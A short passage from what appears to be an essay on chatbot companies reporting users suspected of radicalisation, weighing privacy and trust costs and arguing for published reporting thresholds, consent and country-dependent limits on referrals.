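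Referral also gives recruiters something new to warn about. When the Institute ran its Facebook pilot, privacy campaigners told the BBC that the company was straying into surveillance. If a chatbot company reports users, the man on the gaming server can truthfully tell the boy that someone may read his questions, and the boy may then stop asking them. The company cannot honestly promise that nobody will ever read them, but it can reduce the harm by publishing its threshold for reporting, asking for consent when nobody is in immediate danger, and stating that curiosity about a conspiracy theory does not meet the threshold.

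The threshold should also depend on the country. Davey and colleagues advise against running interventions where a referral could expose someone to unlawful detention or torture. In such places, when a case is worrying but no harm is imminent, a chatbot should give the user information about help without notifying the authorities.
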